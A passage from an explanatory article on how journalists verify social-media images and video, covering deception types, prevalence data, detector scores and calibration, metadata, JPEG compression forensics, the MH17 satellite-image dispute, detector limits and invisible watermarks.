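# Verifying images and video shared on social media: what automated authentication tools can establish and how reliable they are

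## What has to be verified and how to read a tool's answer

Verifying an image or video means finding out where it came from and whether it shows what the person who posted it claims. Journalists were doing this long before social media gave them far more to check and less time to check it. They now do much of the work with software that looks for signs of editing or AI generation, reads hidden marks, or searches the web for earlier copies.

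A checker needs to find out whether a posted image or video is the original file, who made it, where and when it was made, whether anyone has altered it, and whether it shows what the caption claims. The question about the original tends to come first because the checker usually receives a copy, and copying can destroy evidence. *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a Google-led survey of published fact checks, describes an image that circulated as a screenshot of a Facebook post, which itself contained a photograph of a screen. Such images are especially resistant to forensic analysis because photographing a screen captures the picture afresh with a real camera.

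Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. A photograph can be unaltered and have the correct date and location but still mislead, for instance when someone passes off a celebration as a riot.

### Three kinds of deception

*Miscaptioned* footage is genuine but is presented with a false date, place or description. Dufour and colleagues cite a photograph of the Marina Bay Sands resort in Singapore that circulated as a picture of "the Tower One Hotel" in Nakuru, Kenya. The most common form of miscaptioning is recycled footage, which is old material posted as new. An *edited* picture is a genuine one that somebody has partly altered, by hand or with AI, such as a photograph of a flooded subway with a shark digitally added. An *AI-generated* picture comes entirely from a generative model.

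One event can attract more than one kind of misleading content. On 17 October 2026, students, unions and the Yellow Vests movement held a national day of protest in France, and some of it turned violent. *France protests* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, covers an image of protesters throwing fireworks and waving Palestinian flags at the foot of the Eiffel Tower. The image contained an invisible watermark indicating that someone had made or edited it with OpenAI's tools. At the same time, people were sharing old footage dating back to 2023 as if it showed the same unrest. A perfect AI detector would have flagged the Eiffel Tower image but not the old footage.

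Whether an image is fabricated and whether the claim made about it is true are separate questions. The photograph of the Singapore hotel is real, but the claim about it is false. A fabricated image can also accompany a true claim. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) cites fake pictures of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in US custody. He really was in US custody, but the pictures were AI-generated, and one clue was that his clothes did not match those in verified images.

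Some posts use footage that is both AI-made and old. Full Fact's *AI mushroom cloud video shared with false claims it shows Ukraine* (2026) describes an AI-made clip that had been circulating since 2025 when people shared it in October 2026 with false claims about Ukrainian military losses. A search that found the older copies would have undermined any claim that the clip showed recent losses, even if no one had noticed that it was AI-made.

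*MIC* (2026) points out that most detection research has addressed whether an image is fabricated. In *EviScene*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead ask whether the event happened, whether the visible details are right, and whether the context is true. They label the 10,174 images in their benchmark, most of them for training and 1,527 for testing, by those answers alone, so an AI picture of a documented event counts as supported. A newsroom could fairly object that an AI picture of a real arrest, passed off as a photograph, is still false evidence of the arrest.

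### How common each kind is

The largest recent count comes from X. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) introduces CONVEX, a dataset built from Community Notes, which X's users write to correct posts they consider misleading. X displays a note only when enough raters across political lines find it helpful.

The researchers started with about 1.8 million notes, from January 2021 to January 2026, whose writers had marked a post as misleading or potentially misleading. They kept the notes containing words such as "photo" or "footage" and downloaded the posts that were still accessible. That left 66,135 note-post pairs for images and 86,131 for video.

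There were too many pairs to label by hand, so the researchers first labelled each one by checking the note against a keyword list ("photoshopped" pointed to edited, "reused photo" to miscaptioned). They then used Gemma 3, a multimodal model (a general AI model that takes images as well as text), to produce a second label from the post, the picture and the note. Where the two labels disagreed, they ran Gemma again with the keyword label added to its input and used the majority label of the three. They then checked 600 pairs themselves, 100 for each category in each medium.

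| Category | Share of image entries | Share of video entries | Agreement with hand check, images | Agreement with hand check, videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned | 60.2% | 75.6% | 92% | 91% |
| Edited | 23.3% | 9.3% | 95% | 88% |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 12.8% | 91% | 87% |

Labelling errors of around one in ten are too small to overturn gaps of this size. A bigger worry is that the keyword list and the model were both applied to the note, so a label largely reflects what a volunteer believed about the picture. Raters agreed on even one note for only 28% to 36% of posts, depending on the category. A fake that fooled everybody never got a note, so the AI count is probably too low.

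The shares also combine five years of data. AI-generated entries rose throughout the period for which Chrysidis and colleagues plot monthly figures, fastest in recent video, so the current share is likely higher than the average. A count of posts also doesn't measure how much attention they received. Among the 1% of posts with the most likes, reposts and replies, AI-generated images appeared 1.56 times as often as their overall share would predict, while miscaptioned images appeared 0.91 times as often.

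Even so, the table shows the limit of what a detector can do for a checker. Software that spotted every edited or AI-generated file without error would flag about 40% of the CONVEX images and 22% of the videos. It would correctly pass the rest as genuine, even though each has a false story attached.

For *AMMeBa*, 83 trained raters classified claims from 135,838 English-language fact checks, with data collection ending in November 2023. Images with a false context outnumbered altered and synthetic ones at every point with enough data. AI-generated images were a tiny fraction of the altered and synthetic group until early 2023, but by the end of that year they were nearly as common as ordinary photo edits. False context seems to have remained the more common problem for professional fact-checkers since then. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), relying on earlier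 work, ranks genuine images with false captions first among the visual misinformation they handle.

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues found confirmed or suspected AI in 24% of the fact checks that the charity Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026, up from 8% a year earlier. Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) reports that the monthly number of such checks rose from four in November 2024 to at least 27 in October 2025, but warns that the count is not rigorous.

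The 24% is a share of all fact checks, including those of claims with no picture, and the AI material includes audio and two pieces of chatbot text, so it should not be compared with the CONVEX percentages. Fact-checkers also choose what to check and often drop cases they cannot resolve. Even so, only 33 of the 112 published cases had an unequivocal verdict that AI was involved, and in another 13 the fact-checkers called it "almost certain" or close to that. The evidence was often weak. Visible glitches, such as a soldier with three hands, featured in 68 cases, and watermarks, the strongest evidence, in 36.

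In its annual report, Full Fact (2026) still says misleading use of genuine information is more common than outright fabrication, though its examples there are mostly statistics and bar charts.

### What the tools look for

Forensic analysis examines a file for traces left by cameras, editing programs and compression. It also reads the metadata, which is information stored with the picture about the camera, time and software. Trained detectors are models that use what they learned from genuine and fake examples to score how likely a file is to be AI-generated or edited. Watermark readers check for an invisible signal that some AI tools, including Google's and OpenAI's, place in their pictures. Signed records, chiefly Content Credentials, which follow an industry standard called C2PA, list a file's origin and edits under a cryptographic signature that software can check. Search tools, mainly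 reverse image search, take a picture and return web pages with the same or similar pictures.

The useful tools for checking miscaptioned footage are search and, if one exists, a signed record of when and where it was filmed. Methods that analyze pixels are ineffective here, as Dufour and colleagues note, because often nobody has altered the pixels.

### Reading a score

A detector gives each file a *score*, which is higher the more the file resembles the fakes the detector learned from. Someone then chooses a *threshold*, and the tool flags any file that scores above it. Two numbers describe how well the tool works at that threshold: *recall*, the share of fakes it flags, and the *false-alarm rate*, the share of genuine items it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both, so the tool flags fewer genuine items but misses more fakes.

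Researchers often average recall and the share of genuine items correctly accepted into a single score, *balanced accuracy*, on which guessing scores 50%. Tools with similar scores can make very different errors. Wang and colleagues had multimodal models judge, just by looking, whether images showed something factual. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 62.6% and GLM-4.6V had 60.0%. Gemini rejected 96.5% of the false images but also 71% of the true ones, while GLM accepted 95.5% of the true images but caught only 24.4% of the false ones.

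The figure a checker most wants is the chance that a flagged picture is really fake, which depends on the share of fakes among the images checked as well as on the detector's recall and false-alarm rate. If a detector with a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 2% checks 1,000 images, of which 100 are fake, it flags 60 of the fakes and 18 of the 900 genuine images. Of its 78 flags, 60 are right, or 77%. It misses the other 40 fakes, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a picture is genuine.

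On the same 1,000 images, a detector with a recall of 66% and a false-alarm rate of 50% would catch slightly more fakes (66), but it would also flag 450 genuine images. Only 66 of its 516 flags would be right, about 13%. Someone who saw only the recall figures would pick this detector over the other one.

The proportion of a detector's flags that are right depends as much on how many of the images are fake as on the detector itself. If only 10 of the 1,000 images are fake, the detector with the 2% false-alarm rate makes 6 correct flags and about 20 wrong ones, so 23% of its flags are right. If 500 are fake, 97% of its flags are right. A laboratory test in which half the images are fake therefore makes almost any detector's flags look more trustworthy than they would be on an ordinary feed. The assumed 2% is also generous, since Chrysidis and colleagues measured false-alarm rates between 15%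 and 31% for six detectors and multimodal models on images from X.

A result such as "90% AI" can be read as a 90% chance that the picture is AI-generated only if somebody has checked that about nine in ten of the files with that score really are fake, a property known as calibration. The three specialised detectors in the CONVEX study also report their results on different scales: SPAI gives a number, with a cutoff of 0.5; RINE gives verbal grades, with "moderate evidence" or stronger counted as a flag; and B-Free gives a raw number called a logit, with anything above zero counted as AI. The standard formula 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts a logit *x* to a value between 0 and 1, so that 2.2 becomes 0.90, but this conversion does not by itself make the score a probability that the file is fake.

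Calibration holds only for the mix of real and fake files used to establish it. Suppose a detector's scores are well calibrated on a test set that is half fake. The odds that a picture is fake are 1 to 1 before the detector runs and 9 to 1 after a score of 90%, so the score multiplies the odds by nine. On a feed where one picture in ten is fake, the same score raises the odds from 1 to 9 to 1 to 1, so "90% AI" means a 50% chance that the picture is fake. Where one picture in a hundred is fake, it means a chance of about 8%.

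## What traces in a file can show

A tool must base its score for a picture on something in the file. The easiest evidence to read is the metadata, which a phone or camera writes when it saves a photograph.

### Metadata

Cameras mostly store details about a picture in a format called EXIF, which has fields for the camera model, exposure settings, time and sometimes GPS position. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), a study of a large collection of pictures scraped from the web, counted 102,000 images with GPS fields and found full names in many of the fields for the camera's owner or the artist. When a file still has fields like these, a checker may need only minutes to find a time and place to test.

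Metadata fields are weak proof because free programs can rewrite any of them, and a camera whose clock is wrong records a false time even when nobody means to deceive. A date that contradicts the caption is a good reason to ask questions, but a matching date adds only a little support.

Editing programs and some AI tools write their own entries in a file's metadata. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how platforms label AI content, listed the marks in a set of generated files before they were uploaded. An image from Meta's tool had the metadata entry "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", while one from the company Luma had no AI label in its metadata. An entry like Meta's is fairly good evidence that a picture is AI-generated, though anyone trying to discredit a genuine photograph could type one in.

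Most metadata never reaches a checker who downloads a picture from social media. IPTC, which maintains a widely used photo metadata standard, tested several platforms in spring 2019 and found that Facebook kept a few EXIF fields about rights and removed the others. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) reports that some platforms still remove metadata on upload. A screenshot also lacks the original's metadata. Missing metadata is therefore normal for a posted picture and no sign of tampering. To use metadata, a checker usually has to ask the uploader for the original file.

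### Gaps left by saving twice

Compression leaves traces that are harder to fake, because they are in the picture data itself. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, cuts a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns, which range from plain grey through broad stripes to a fine checkerboard. The amount of each pattern in a block is called a *coefficient*. To save space, the program divides each coefficient by a step size and stores the answer rounded to a whole number. When somebody opens the file, the software multiplies each stored number by the step size, so every restored coefficient is a multiple of the step. Lower quality settings use larger steps.

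Suppose a camera saves one of these patterns with a step of 10, and somebody then resaves the photograph in an editor with a step of 6. The second save rounds each multiple of 10 to the nearest multiple of 6.

| After the first save | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the second save | 0 | 12 | 18 | 30 | 42 | 48 | 60 |

No coefficients fall on 6, 24, 36 or 54. All four are multiples of 6, so a picture saved only once, with a step of 6, would normally have coefficients at each of them. A chart of the coefficients therefore has gaps, in a pattern that repeats every 30.

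*Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization* (Kwon, Nam and colleagues, 2021) gives the general rule. With a first step q₁ and a second step q₂, the file stores a coefficient u as round(round(u/q₁) × q₁/q₂). The sequence of full and empty values repeats every q₁/gcd(q₁, q₂) stored values, where gcd is the greatest common divisor. In the example, that is 10/2, or 5. In the paper's own example, a picture is saved at quality 70 and then at 90. For one pattern the steps are 7 and 2, and by the paper's formula four in every seven values stay empty.

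The gaps appear when the second save uses a smaller step than the first. If the order is reversed, with a step of 6 and then 10, every multiple of 10 receives some values, and the only trace is that some multiples receive more than others. Two saves with the same step leave hardly any trace.

Anyone who crops a photograph saves it a second time, so traces of a second save do not show that a picture was faked. They become useful when one part of the picture lacks them. Suppose somebody pastes a figure from another photograph into this one and saves the result. The background has been compressed twice, first by the camera and then by the editor, so its coefficients have the gaps. The figure may also have been compressed before, but its old 8 by 8 grid has only a 1 in 64 chance of lining up with the new one. When the grids do not line up, each new block mixes pixels from several old blocks,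 and the figure's coefficients fill the gaps at 6, 24 and 36, as in a picture saved once.

A program can then mark the blocks where the gaps are missing. Those blocks have a different history from the rest of the image, whether they show a soldier pasted in to deceive or a newspaper's logo. In real files, the "empty" values may be only nearly empty. Kwon and colleagues point out that camera makers and editing programs round in different ways, and that some information is lost between saves when the software turns coefficients back into whole-number pixel values.

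When someone then posts the picture on social media, the platform may save it again. If the platform uses a larger step, say 15, the background's 12s and 18s move to 15, and its 42s and 48s to 45. In the pasted figure, the 6s move to 0, and the 24s and 36s to 30. Both regions now have coefficients at every multiple of 15, without the earlier gaps.

The counts still differ between the background and the figure. If all the original values were equally common, the background would have twice as many coefficients at 15 as at 30, while the figure would have only two-thirds as many at 15 as at 30. But a tool needs many blocks to distinguish this difference from ordinary variation in the picture's content, and a small pasted object may cover only a few dozen. Resizing does more damage, because it blends neighbouring pixels before the platform divides them into a new grid.

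How much of a file's traces survives uploading depends on the platform. For *TrueFake* (2025), researchers uploaded 60,000 real and synthetic images to Facebook, X and Telegram. X and Telegram each used a consistent JPEG quality (85 for Telegram), while Facebook varied the quality by image and distorted the images most. *Stego Battlefield* (2026) reports that some platforms now compress only weakly or almost without loss, though it tested only ten images per platform. *SDiFL* (2025) compared several programs that map edited regions and found that all of them did worse on images that social networks had compressed.

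### Error level analysis and the MH17 images

Error level analysis, or ELA, is a cruder use of compression history that free websites have made popular. The program resaves the picture at a known quality, subtracts the result from the original file and displays the difference. If the whole picture has been through the same compression, every part should change by about the same amount, so a part that changes by a different amount may have come from somewhere else.

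The amount of change also depends on what the picture shows. In a patch of clear sky, nearly all the coefficients are zero, and another save leaves them unchanged because zero is a multiple of every step. A block containing lettering or foliage has many larger coefficients, and the new save shifts most of them. With a new step of 6, for example, a 10 becomes 12 and a 20 becomes 18. Edges and texture therefore appear bright and smooth areas dark even in an unedited photograph, so treating brightness as a sign of editing would flag nearly every picture.

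Hany Farid's "JPEG ghost" method is similar to ELA but more thorough, saving the picture at a range of quality settings. *Dual JPEG Compatibility* (2024) explains that a region previously compressed at one of these settings barely changes when saved at it again, so it shows up as a dark patch, or ghost, in the difference between the picture and the saved copy. Because the method partly compares a region with itself at other settings, the picture's content affects the result less than it does in ELA.

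ELA became the subject of a public dispute in 2015. On 17 July 2014, a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Four days later, Russia's Defence Ministry published six satellite images to suggest that Ukrainian forces were responsible. One of them, dated 17 July, showed a Ukrainian base that a Buk missile launcher had apparently left since 14 July.

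The investigative group Bellingcat studied this picture and one other in *Forensic Analysis of Satellite Images Released by the Russian Ministry of Defense* (2015). The metadata listed Adobe Photoshop CS5 as the program that had produced the file. Bellingcat ran ELA on the website FotoForensics and found five areas with different error levels. It attributed some of the differences to added labels and a strip along the bottom, and the darkness of the left cloud in the ELA result to brightening. It found the right cloud suspicious because the cloud had sharp outlines, so blur could not explain why it differed from the ground beside it. A similar cloud in a Google Earth picture showed no such difference. Bellingcat thought it "highly likely" that somebody had added the cloud, but its summary went further and said the analysis "clearly and undoubtedly" proved that the dates were false and that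 someone had altered the images in Photoshop.

Jens Kriese, a German image forensics specialist, objected in *Der Spiegel* that a Photoshop entry in the metadata proves nothing. Sputnik (2015), a Russian state outlet with an interest in the matter, repeated his remarks. He was right about this, because anyone who adds labels to a satellite image in Photoshop and exports it for a website can leave the same entry, and the ministry's pictures did have labels. The cloud comparison was also weak, since one reference picture with its own history of saving cannot show how much error levels vary between clouds.

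In 2016 Dill, Lewis and colleagues, arms-control researchers, re-examined the images with Tungstène, a professional package that maps compression, noise and copied pixels separately. They agreed with Bellingcat that somebody had altered the clouds. But they were more confident about the left cloud, which Bellingcat had explained as harmless brightening, than about the right one, on which Bellingcat had built its case. Because the two analyses disagree about which cloud shows the alteration, neither map deserves much confidence on its own. Dill and colleagues also complained about the poor quality of the files and asked Russia for the originals. Neal Krawetz, the founder of FotoForensics, called a report that was apparently this one "outright fraud", according to Parry (2016), in *‘Fraud’ Alleged in NYT’s MH-17 Report*, on the partisan site Consortium News.

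Bellingcat's comparison of the Russian pictures with dated satellite images was better evidence against them than its analysis of error levels. Dillon (2015), in *Fake MH17 satellite pics*, reported for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle that a farmer's field had visible rows in images from 2 July and 21 July 2014. The rows were missing from an image from May, and they seemed to be missing from the Russian picture as well. For a follow-up, Bellingcat (2015) obtained a commercial satellite image of the base from 17 July, taken within 36 minutes of the time Russia had given. Other people can repeat such comparisons, and a wrong date discredits the picture as evidence whether or not somebody added a cloud to it.

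### Sensor noise, shadows and perspective

A camera's sensor leaves a mark of its own. Small manufacturing flaws make some of its pixels slightly more sensitive than others, and the pattern differs from one sensor to the next. A common model of this is

image = scene + scene × K + noise

where K is the sensor's fixed pattern and the noise is random and new in every shot. If a pixel has a K of 0.01, it reads 101 where the true brightness is 100, and 202 where it is 200. In a black area the pattern vanishes.

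A single photograph does not reveal a camera's fixed noise pattern. If the random noise is around 3 brightness levels, it hides a fixed shift of 1 level. Someone who has the camera, or many photographs from it, can recover the pattern with software that smooths each photograph, subtracts the smoothed version to isolate the noise, and averages the noise across the photographs. Averaging 50 photographs cuts the random noise by a factor of √50, about seven, to roughly 0.4 levels, so the fixed pattern becomes visible. The software then tests whether the noise in the disputed picture matches this pattern. A match links the picture to that camera, and a patch that doesn't match may have been edited.

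A match between an image's noise and a phone's sensor noise pattern can be strong evidence when investigators have the phone. It is little use with an anonymous post, because nobody has reference photographs from the camera. Compression also weakens fine noise, and resizing moves the image's pixels out of line with the sensor pattern.

Software can still look for inconsistencies within one picture when it has no reference for comparison. Most sensors measure only one colour at each pixel and fill in the other two from its neighbours. This creates a regular relation between neighbouring pixels, which an edit may break. Kwon and colleagues list this among the traces that researchers use. Generated pictures can have other regularities. In a reporting guide, the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) describes star-like shapes that appear when software analyses the noise in these pictures.

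Shadows and perspective are much coarser evidence, so social media compression hardly disturbs them. A line from the tip of an object's shadow through the tip of the object leads towards the light. In a photograph with one light source, all such lines should meet at a single point, often outside the frame. Parallel edges, such as the rails of a straight track, also meet at one vanishing point, as do the lines that join objects to their reflections in still water.

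GIJN's guide gives reporters simplified versions of these tests, some of which would wrongly flag real photographs as fake. One is to check that all shadows point in the same direction, but perspective makes parallel shadows fan out across a picture, and a slope or a kerb bends them. Another is to treat more than one vanishing point for a building as a sign of AI, although any building seen from its corner has two, one for each wall.

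Done properly, the geometric checks can expose a composite or a generated scene. Many pictures have too few clear shadows or straight lines for them, though. (Shadows can also help to date a scene, but only once a checker knows where it is.)

### How a trained detector works

All these methods look for a trace that somebody already understood, whereas a trained detector learns which traces to use from examples. Developers collect genuine and fake pictures, label them and train a neural network on them, adjusting it automatically until it can tell them apart. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, its *features*, and combines these into a score, which the tool compares with a threshold.

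Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes*, built a detector based on the small, local mistakes that modern generators tend to make. If 4 of the 256 patches in a picture have a defect, averaging over the whole picture shrinks the defect's signal to a sixty-fourth of its size. So the detector describes each patch separately with a general-purpose vision network, then passes each description through a small second network trained to separate the patches of real pictures from those of generated ones. A new picture's score is the distance between its collection of patches and those of a set of genuine reference pictures.

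Researchers can sometimes say what trace a detector's features pick up. *DeepFake-o-meter v2.0* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a free website that offers 18 detectors. One of them, NPR, detects the pattern left among neighbouring pixels when a generator enlarges a small internal picture to full size. Often, though, nobody knows exactly what a network has learned, and it can learn any difference that separates the real training pictures from the generated ones. Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary whole-picture detector on real cats and generated dogs, then tested it on real dogs and generated cats. Its accuracy dropped sharply because it had largely learned to tell cats from dogs. The accuracy of their patch-based version stayed about the same.

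Nobody would build a commercial detector that way, but the same problem can arise less visibly. For example, all the genuine training pictures might come from phones, while all the fakes come straight from the generator without passing through a social network. The detector may then treat the marks of ordinary compression as a sign that a picture is real.

Training also limits what a detector can recognise. In February 2024, staff of the human-rights group WITNESS tested several free or cheap detectors and reported the results in GIJN's *Spotting Deepfakes in an Election Year*. One plugin, designed to spot faces made by an older type of generator, did well on such faces but rated a face from Midjourney, which works differently, as probably real. A low score can mean that a picture is genuine or that the detector was not trained on images from its generator.

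A score also does not show what somebody changed. CJR's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025) points out that a reporter learns very little from a rating of "70 percent human" about which parts of a photograph are artificial or whether the change matters. Someone may only have corrected the colours with an AI tool.

Some detectors also return a map of suspect regions. Developers train them on edited pictures paired with masks that mark the altered pixels. CAT-Net, built by Kwon and colleagues, has one branch that processes the pixels and another that processes the JPEG coefficients. Kwon and colleagues trained it to tell pictures saved once from pictures saved twice before training it to find edits. It has in effect learned the double-compression test from examples, and it combines that test with traces of the camera. The map shows a checker where to look,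 which a single score does not, but it may also highlight something harmless, such as a logo.

For video, the simplest approach is to score each frame and combine the scores, but the result depends heavily on how they are combined. In a ten-second clip of 300 frames, a fake face might appear in 30 frames that score 0.9, while the other 270 score 0.1. The average is 0.18, which suggests the clip is genuine. Using the highest score, 0.9, catches the fake, but one blurry frame can then be enough to flag a genuine clip.

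Other video detectors use the changes between frames. Ju and colleagues describe one, FTCN, whose design largely prevents the network from using detail within a frame, so it has to learn from how the picture changes over time. Another, LIPINC, is designed to detect altered lip movements. It checks for inconsistencies between the mouth in neighbouring frames and in frames elsewhere in the clip where the mouth is in a similar position. In 2024 every video detector on the DeepFake-o-meter site targeted swapped faces or altered lips, so none had learned to recognise a generated clip without people in it, such as one of a flood.

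### Judging whether a scene is plausible

A multimodal model can check details of the scene, such as whether the signs contain real words or the clothes suit the weather. GIJN's guide mentions a video said to show an Israeli missile strike on Evin prison in Iran. The footage was supposedly filmed in summer, but the shrubs had no leaves. Somebody had generated it from a photograph taken in 2023.

Unlike a statistical trace in the pixels, a visible clue such as a bare shrub survives heavy compression and can be checked by eye. But visible clues become less reliable as generators get better at scenes, and real events can look odd too. GIJN's guide describes an experienced fact-checker who declared an AI-generated picture authentic because the hand had five fingers. Extra fingers had been a useful clue in 2023, but by 2025 the leading generators mostly drew hands correctly. A normal hand is therefore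 no longer evidence that a picture is real, though an impossible one is still good evidence of AI.

Models also wrongly reject true images, as Gemini did with most of those in the test by Wang and colleagues. A model may also cite "unnatural noise" without having measured any noise. The useful parts of its answer are the details a checker can confirm, such as a misspelt street sign.

### The ceiling on any detector

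There is a limit to how well any detector can separate fake pictures from genuine ones using the file alone. For each possible picture x, let G(x) be its probability among genuine pictures and F(x) its probability among fakes. A detector's recall is the sum of F(x) over the pictures it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the sum of G(x) over the same pictures, so recall minus the false-alarm rate is the sum of F(x) − G(x). This difference is largest when the detector flags exactly those pictures that are more common among fakes than among genuine pictures. The maximum is the *total variation distance* (TV) between genuine and fake pictures.

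TV is the largest possible gap, under any sorting rule, between the share of fakes the rule picks out and the share of genuine pictures it picks out. It is 0 if fakes and genuine pictures follow the same distribution and 1 if no picture could have come from both sources. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), which deals with AI-written text, compares the two sources to lotteries and detection to guessing which lottery issued a given ticket. If both could have issued it, the ticket alone isn't enough to tell which one did.

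It follows that

recall − false-alarm rate ≤ TV

balanced accuracy = (1 + recall − false-alarm rate)/2 ≤ (1 + TV)/2

*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) gives the first line for detectors of AI text. The second is another form of a standard result that Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) set out for pictures and video in *Rethinking Visual Provenance*: when half the items are fake, the smallest possible error rate is (1 − TV)/2. In their example, people make an all-black clip three times out of four and an all-white one otherwise, and an AI does the reverse, so TV is one half. The best rule is to call every black clip human and every white clip AI, which is right 75% of the time.

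If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of genuine and fake images is 0.2, no detector can have a balanced accuracy above 60%. One detector at that limit might catch 60% of fakes and wrongly flag 40% of genuine images, while another might catch 22% and wrongly flag 2%. Given 1,000 images, 100 of them fake, the second would flag 22 fakes and 18 genuine images, so nearly half its flags would be wrong, and it would miss 78 fakes.

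Some pictures can still be identified with certainty even when a detector's average accuracy cannot be high. The total variation distance (TV) would also be 0.2 if one fake in five had a defect that no camera could produce and the other four were statistically identical to photographs. The best detector would flag that fifth without error but could only guess about the rest.

The same mathematics applies when platforms process a file. Gao and colleagues show that if genuine and fake pictures go through identical processing, TV cannot rise. Recompression by a platform can therefore lower the limit on detector performance or leave it unchanged, and no filter that a checker applies afterwards can reverse the loss. A particular detector may still do better on a filtered picture, since it may have been performing well below that limit.

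Nobody knows what TV is for real photographs and the generators now in use. As Gao and colleagues stress, the formula takes TV as given and does not estimate it. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (Aczel, Vettor and colleagues, 2025) proves that if generated pictures follow exactly the same distribution as genuine ones, a detector can do no better than always guessing the more common kind. Despite the paper's title, the proof does not show whether generators will ever reach that point.

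Aczel and colleagues trained a generator on each of 19 sets of small pictures, then trained detectors to tell its pictures from real ones. The largest detector, once fully trained for the task, was almost perfect on most of the sets. On one set, of medical scans, they also varied the resolution. Most of the detectors struggled at 32 by 32 pixels, but all of them were very accurate at 128 by 128. The generators were modest and the pictures tiny, so these accuracies do not apply to current products. The effect of resolution probably does, so it is worth looking for a larger copy before running a detector on a thumbnail.

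The bound also applies to one item at a time. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* cites a result that reliable detection takes on the order of 1/TV² independent samples, or about 25 for a total variation distance (TV) of 0.2. A checker with dozens of pictures from one account may therefore be able to judge the account more reliably than any single picture. The pictures would have to come from the same kind of source and be independent of one another. Neighbouring frames of a video are not independent.

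The limit does not apply to evidence from outside the pixels. A fake that no detector could tell from a photograph can still show a field without the rows it had that week, or appear online months before the event it supposedly records. The company that makes a generator can also raise TV deliberately by adding a watermark, a signal that photographs do not contain, to every picture the generator produces.

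## What watermarks and signed records can show

Companies that make AI generators can mark their output by hiding a watermark in the pixels or attaching a signed record to the file. Verification software then only has to find a known signal, which is much easier than judging whether a picture looks artificial.

### How a hidden pattern works

The simple scheme below illustrates the principle but is not any product's design. An 800 by 600 picture has 480,000 pixels. The generator's maker splits them into 48 scattered groups of 10,000, gives each pixel a plus or minus sign at random, and keeps the split and the signs secret. Each group stores one bit, a 1 or a 0, of a 48-bit code. To store a 1, the software makes the group's plus pixels one level brighter and its minus pixels one level darker. To store a 0, it does the opposite. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, so a one-level change is too small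 to see.

To read a bit, the detector adds the brightness of the group's plus pixels and subtracts the brightness of its minus pixels. The signs are unrelated to what the picture shows, so the scene mostly cancels out. If brightness typically varies by 20 levels, the scene leaves a remainder of around 20 × √10,000, or 2,000, in either direction. The watermark adds 10,000 for a 1 and subtracts 10,000 for a 0, so the detector almost never misreads a bit.

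An unmarked picture also yields 48 bits, because each total still comes out positive or negative. If every bit has an even chance of matching the code, about 24 of them will. The detector therefore counts the matches and reports a watermark only when there are enough. *The Stable Signature* (2023), which describes a watermark built into an image generator, uses this kind of test and the same coin-flip assumption. If the detector requires at least 44 matches, the chance that an unmarked picture passes is

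(194,580 + 17,296 + 1,128 + 48 + 1) / 2⁴⁸ ≈ 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 8 in 10 billion. The numbers in brackets count the ways to get exactly 44, 45, 46, 47 and 48 matches, and 2⁴⁸ is the number of possible codes. A service that checked a million unmarked pictures a day would expect one false match in roughly three and a half years.

The detector doesn't require all 48 matches because files get damaged. If a platform's compression removes 80% of the pattern, the watermark shifts each total by only 2,000, which is no more than the scene's usual remainder. The detector then reads each bit correctly about 84% of the time. The table shows the trade-off at three thresholds.

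| Matches required | Chance that an unmarked picture passes | Share of the damaged copies found |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 in 281 trillion | 0.02% |
| 44 | 8 in 10 billion | 10% |
| 40 | 1.7 in a million | 65% |

### What the calculation leaves out

The tiny chances in the middle column are correct only if the 48 bits behave like separate, fair coin flips when there is no watermark, and real detectors may not work that way. If the bits came in pairs that always agreed, for example, the detector would in effect be flipping only 24 coins. An unmarked picture would then reach 44 matches about 18 times in a million, some 24,000 times as often as calculated.

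Real systems depart from the assumption to varying degrees. *WARP* (2026), a benchmark of invisible image watermarks, tested it on TrustMark, a method with a 100-bit code, using 100,000 unmarked photographs. The bits were not perfectly independent, but at false-alarm rates of up to 1% the calculated and measured recall differed only slightly. This supports using the calculation at ordinary thresholds, but 100,000 photographs are far too few to test rates of a few in 10 billion.

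According to *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a tester needs 3,688 independent unmarked files to rule out a false alarm rate above 1 in 1,000, even if the detector raises no false alarms on any of them. By the same arithmetic, confirming a rate of 8 in 10 billion would take nearly five billion files.

The calculation also covers only the comparison of bits. Someone checking a file usually sees the result through a website or chatbot, which can return the result for a different file or misreport what the detector found. If that software wrongly reports a watermark once in 100,000 checks, the false-alarm rate is about 1 in 100,000, however unlikely it is that 44 bits would match by chance.

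Damage to the file mostly causes misses. In the simple scheme, cutting a single column of pixels from the left edge would shift every remaining pixel and scramble the code. Commercial watermarks are designed to tolerate cropping, with mixed success. In July 2026, Meta previewed a tool that looks for the watermark in pictures from its Muse Image generator. A Reuters analysis, *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped* (Vyas and Davis, 2026), tested the tool on 40 of these pictures. It recognised all 40 originals but missed 22 (55%) after the reporters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size. Meta's website had said that the tool could identify cropped images. The company replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal. Forty pictures are too few for a precise rate, but they show that an ordinary crop can defeat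 this watermark.

### SynthID

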